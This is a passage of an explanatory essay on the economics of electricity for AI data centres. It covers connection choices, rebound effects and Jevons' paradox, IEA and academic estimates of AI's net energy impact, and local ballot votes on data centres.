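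Other customers or taxpayers would cover a shortfall of $58 million a year for the factory and $8 million for the data centre. The factory's 470 extra jobs therefore cost the public $50 million a year, or about $106,000 per job. If the average worker earns $20,000 a year more there than in another job, workers gain less than $10 million in total. Unless the factory has other large benefits, such as lower emissions, the data centre is the better choice.

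Officials might well choose the factory anyway, because voters are more likely to notice a factory opening than $50 million spread across millions of bills. Applicants also have reason to exaggerate how many jobs they will create, and the government may not find out until years after it has granted the connection. The government could reduce this problem by charging both applicants the full cost of supply and taking back capacity from a company that breaks its promises.

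### When extra electricity use is a gain

The economists Borenstein and Gillingham regard extra use after an efficiency gain as a benefit unless the harm to others outweighs it. If the price covers the full cost of supply and all the harm, people buy an extra unit only if it is worth at least that much to them.

Even backfire can make society better off. Suppose an AI task becomes cheaper, falling from 10 cents to 6, and uses 20 per cent less energy. People respond by running 140 tasks instead of 100:

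- Users save 4 cents on each of the 100 tasks they would have run anyway, or 400 cents.
- The 40 new tasks are worth between 6 and 10 cents each. At an average of 8, users gain 2 cents per task, or 80 cents.
- Energy use rises by 12 per cent, because 140 × 0.8 = 112.

The total gain is 480 cents. If the energy for each original task caused h cents of harm, the total harm rises from 100h to 112h cents. The change makes society worse off only if 12h exceeds 480, so the energy for a task costing 10 cents would have to cause more than 40 cents of harm.

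Climate damage from AI is probably well below that level. At $200 a tonne, an efficient gas plant causes about $74 of damage per megawatt-hour. That is about 5 per cent of the revenue from running AI chips on a megawatt-hour at the lowest rent given earlier, but 125 per cent of the revenue from the newer mining machine in early December. A carbon price would therefore hardly reduce AI computing but would make much of the mining that runs on gas power unprofitable. This supports charging both industries for the same harm, even though the effects would differ, instead of banning one.

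Critics reply that most data centres don't pay for all the harm they cause. Most American power stations pay nothing for their carbon emissions, and even an emissions cap like Europe's doesn't cover a data centre's noise or water use.

Households also can't bid as much for electricity as technology companies can. A poor family may turn down its heating when electricity becomes more expensive, while an AI company barely notices the increase. The family bids less because it has less money, even though losing the electricity may hurt it more. In their argument, Borenstein and Gillingham add up gains and losses in dollars, so they treat a dollar lost by the family as no worse than a dollar lost by the company.

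A government can partly answer this objection by charging data centres a high price for electricity and sharing the proceeds. If Québec supplied all 2,500 megawatts requested, each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $200 million a year, which the province could use to lower household bills. The welfare argument is much weaker if households bear the higher costs and never receive the money.

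### Whether AI saves energy elsewhere

In *Jevons' Paradox*, Masley defends AI's growth on different grounds, arguing that only total emissions matter for the climate. As solar panels became cheaper, factories made many more of them and used more energy in total, but this was good for the climate because a panel prevents far more emissions than its production causes. Masley thinks AI will probably also prevent more emissions than it causes, by improving things like power grids, heating, traffic and materials, but stresses how uncertain this is.

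One example is Google's estimate that five of its products, including Maps, helped to prevent about 26 million tonnes of emissions in 2024. That equals 14 per cent of the 180 million tonnes that all data centres emitted. As a counterexample, Masley also cites self-driving cars, which may use less fuel per kilometre but make travel so cheap and easy that total emissions rise.

A weakness of the comparison with solar panels is that every additional panel generates clean power, while most additional AI computing has nothing to do with saving energy. If route planning and building controls need 1 per cent of AI's electricity, doubling the other 99 per cent adds emissions without preventing any. A reader commenting on the essay similarly argues that generative AI accounts for most of the growth in electricity use, while most of the energy savings come from other kinds of AI. Masley's argument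 therefore supports particular uses of AI much better than it supports AI growth in general.

The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules a year by 2035, or 3 per cent of the world's final energy consumption. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. But companies would first have to overcome obstacles such as a lack of digital skills, which energy companies named as the largest barrier in the agency's survey.

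AI could also speed up economic growth, which the agency estimates would raise energy demand in 2035 by 1 to 4 per cent. After subtracting the 3 per cent saving, the net change would range from roughly 2 per cent less energy to 1 per cent more. Wide adoption would increase both the savings and the growth, so AI's net effect on energy demand outside data centres could be close to zero even if it transforms many industries. The agency expects energy policy and other technology to affect demand much more.

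A study from July 2026, *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, is more pessimistic. It estimates how AI would change energy use in American workplaces and freight transport, leaving out data centres and entirely new services:

change in energy use = energy affected × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + growth in activity) − 1]

If AI makes deliveries 20 per cent more efficient, energy use falls unless the number of deliveries grows by more than 25 per cent, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The table converts the central estimates for full adoption into terawatt-hours of all kinds of energy:

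| Sector | Change | Range covering 90% of the model's results |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings | −64 | −147 to +23 |
| Industry | +366 | +144 to +642 |
| Commercial and freight transport | +328 | +117 to +592 |
| Total | +633 | +152 to +1,207 |

The total is about 6 per cent of these sectors' energy use and more than twice the 256 terawatt-hours that American data centres used in 2025. Commercial buildings save energy because cheaper heating or scheduling creates little demand for extra offices. In industry and transport, lower costs lead to more production and journeys.

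These results depend heavily on assumptions about demand. The study multiplies a basic growth response by 0.3 to 0.7 for commercial buildings and by 1.5 to 2.5 for industry and transport. Energy use rises when the multiplier is above roughly 0.8, so the choice of multipliers almost determines which sectors save energy. No estimates of AI's own rebound exist for these sectors, so the study relies on earlier research, including work on ride-hailing and self-driving cars. It also cites a long-run rebound of about 32 per cent for road transport, which would leave about two-thirds of the saving. A stricter method of converting published rebound rates into growth in activity halves the total increase.

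Adoption in industry and transport is still below 1 per cent on the study's measure, so hardly any of this has happened yet. The study is a reasonable warning about what cheaper production and transport could do, but weak evidence that AI will raise energy use overall. Masley's expectation of a net saving is just as hard to confirm. Measuring companies' energy use and output before and after they adopt AI would provide better evidence on both claims.

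### Local votes in the United States

In November 2026, residents of some American communities voted directly on data centres in local ballot measures, so the decision did not rest with officials or the highest bidder.

Unlike an auction, a vote gives a poor household as much say as a rich one. It also lets residents weigh harms that are hard to price, such as noise. But people outside the town who would use the data centre have no vote, and neither do those who would live near it if it were built elsewhere. A yes-or-no question also can't show whether residents would accept a data centre that paid for its own power lines or lowered their taxes. If a town's refusal sends the project to a region that burns more coal, residents avoid the local harm but total emissions may rise.
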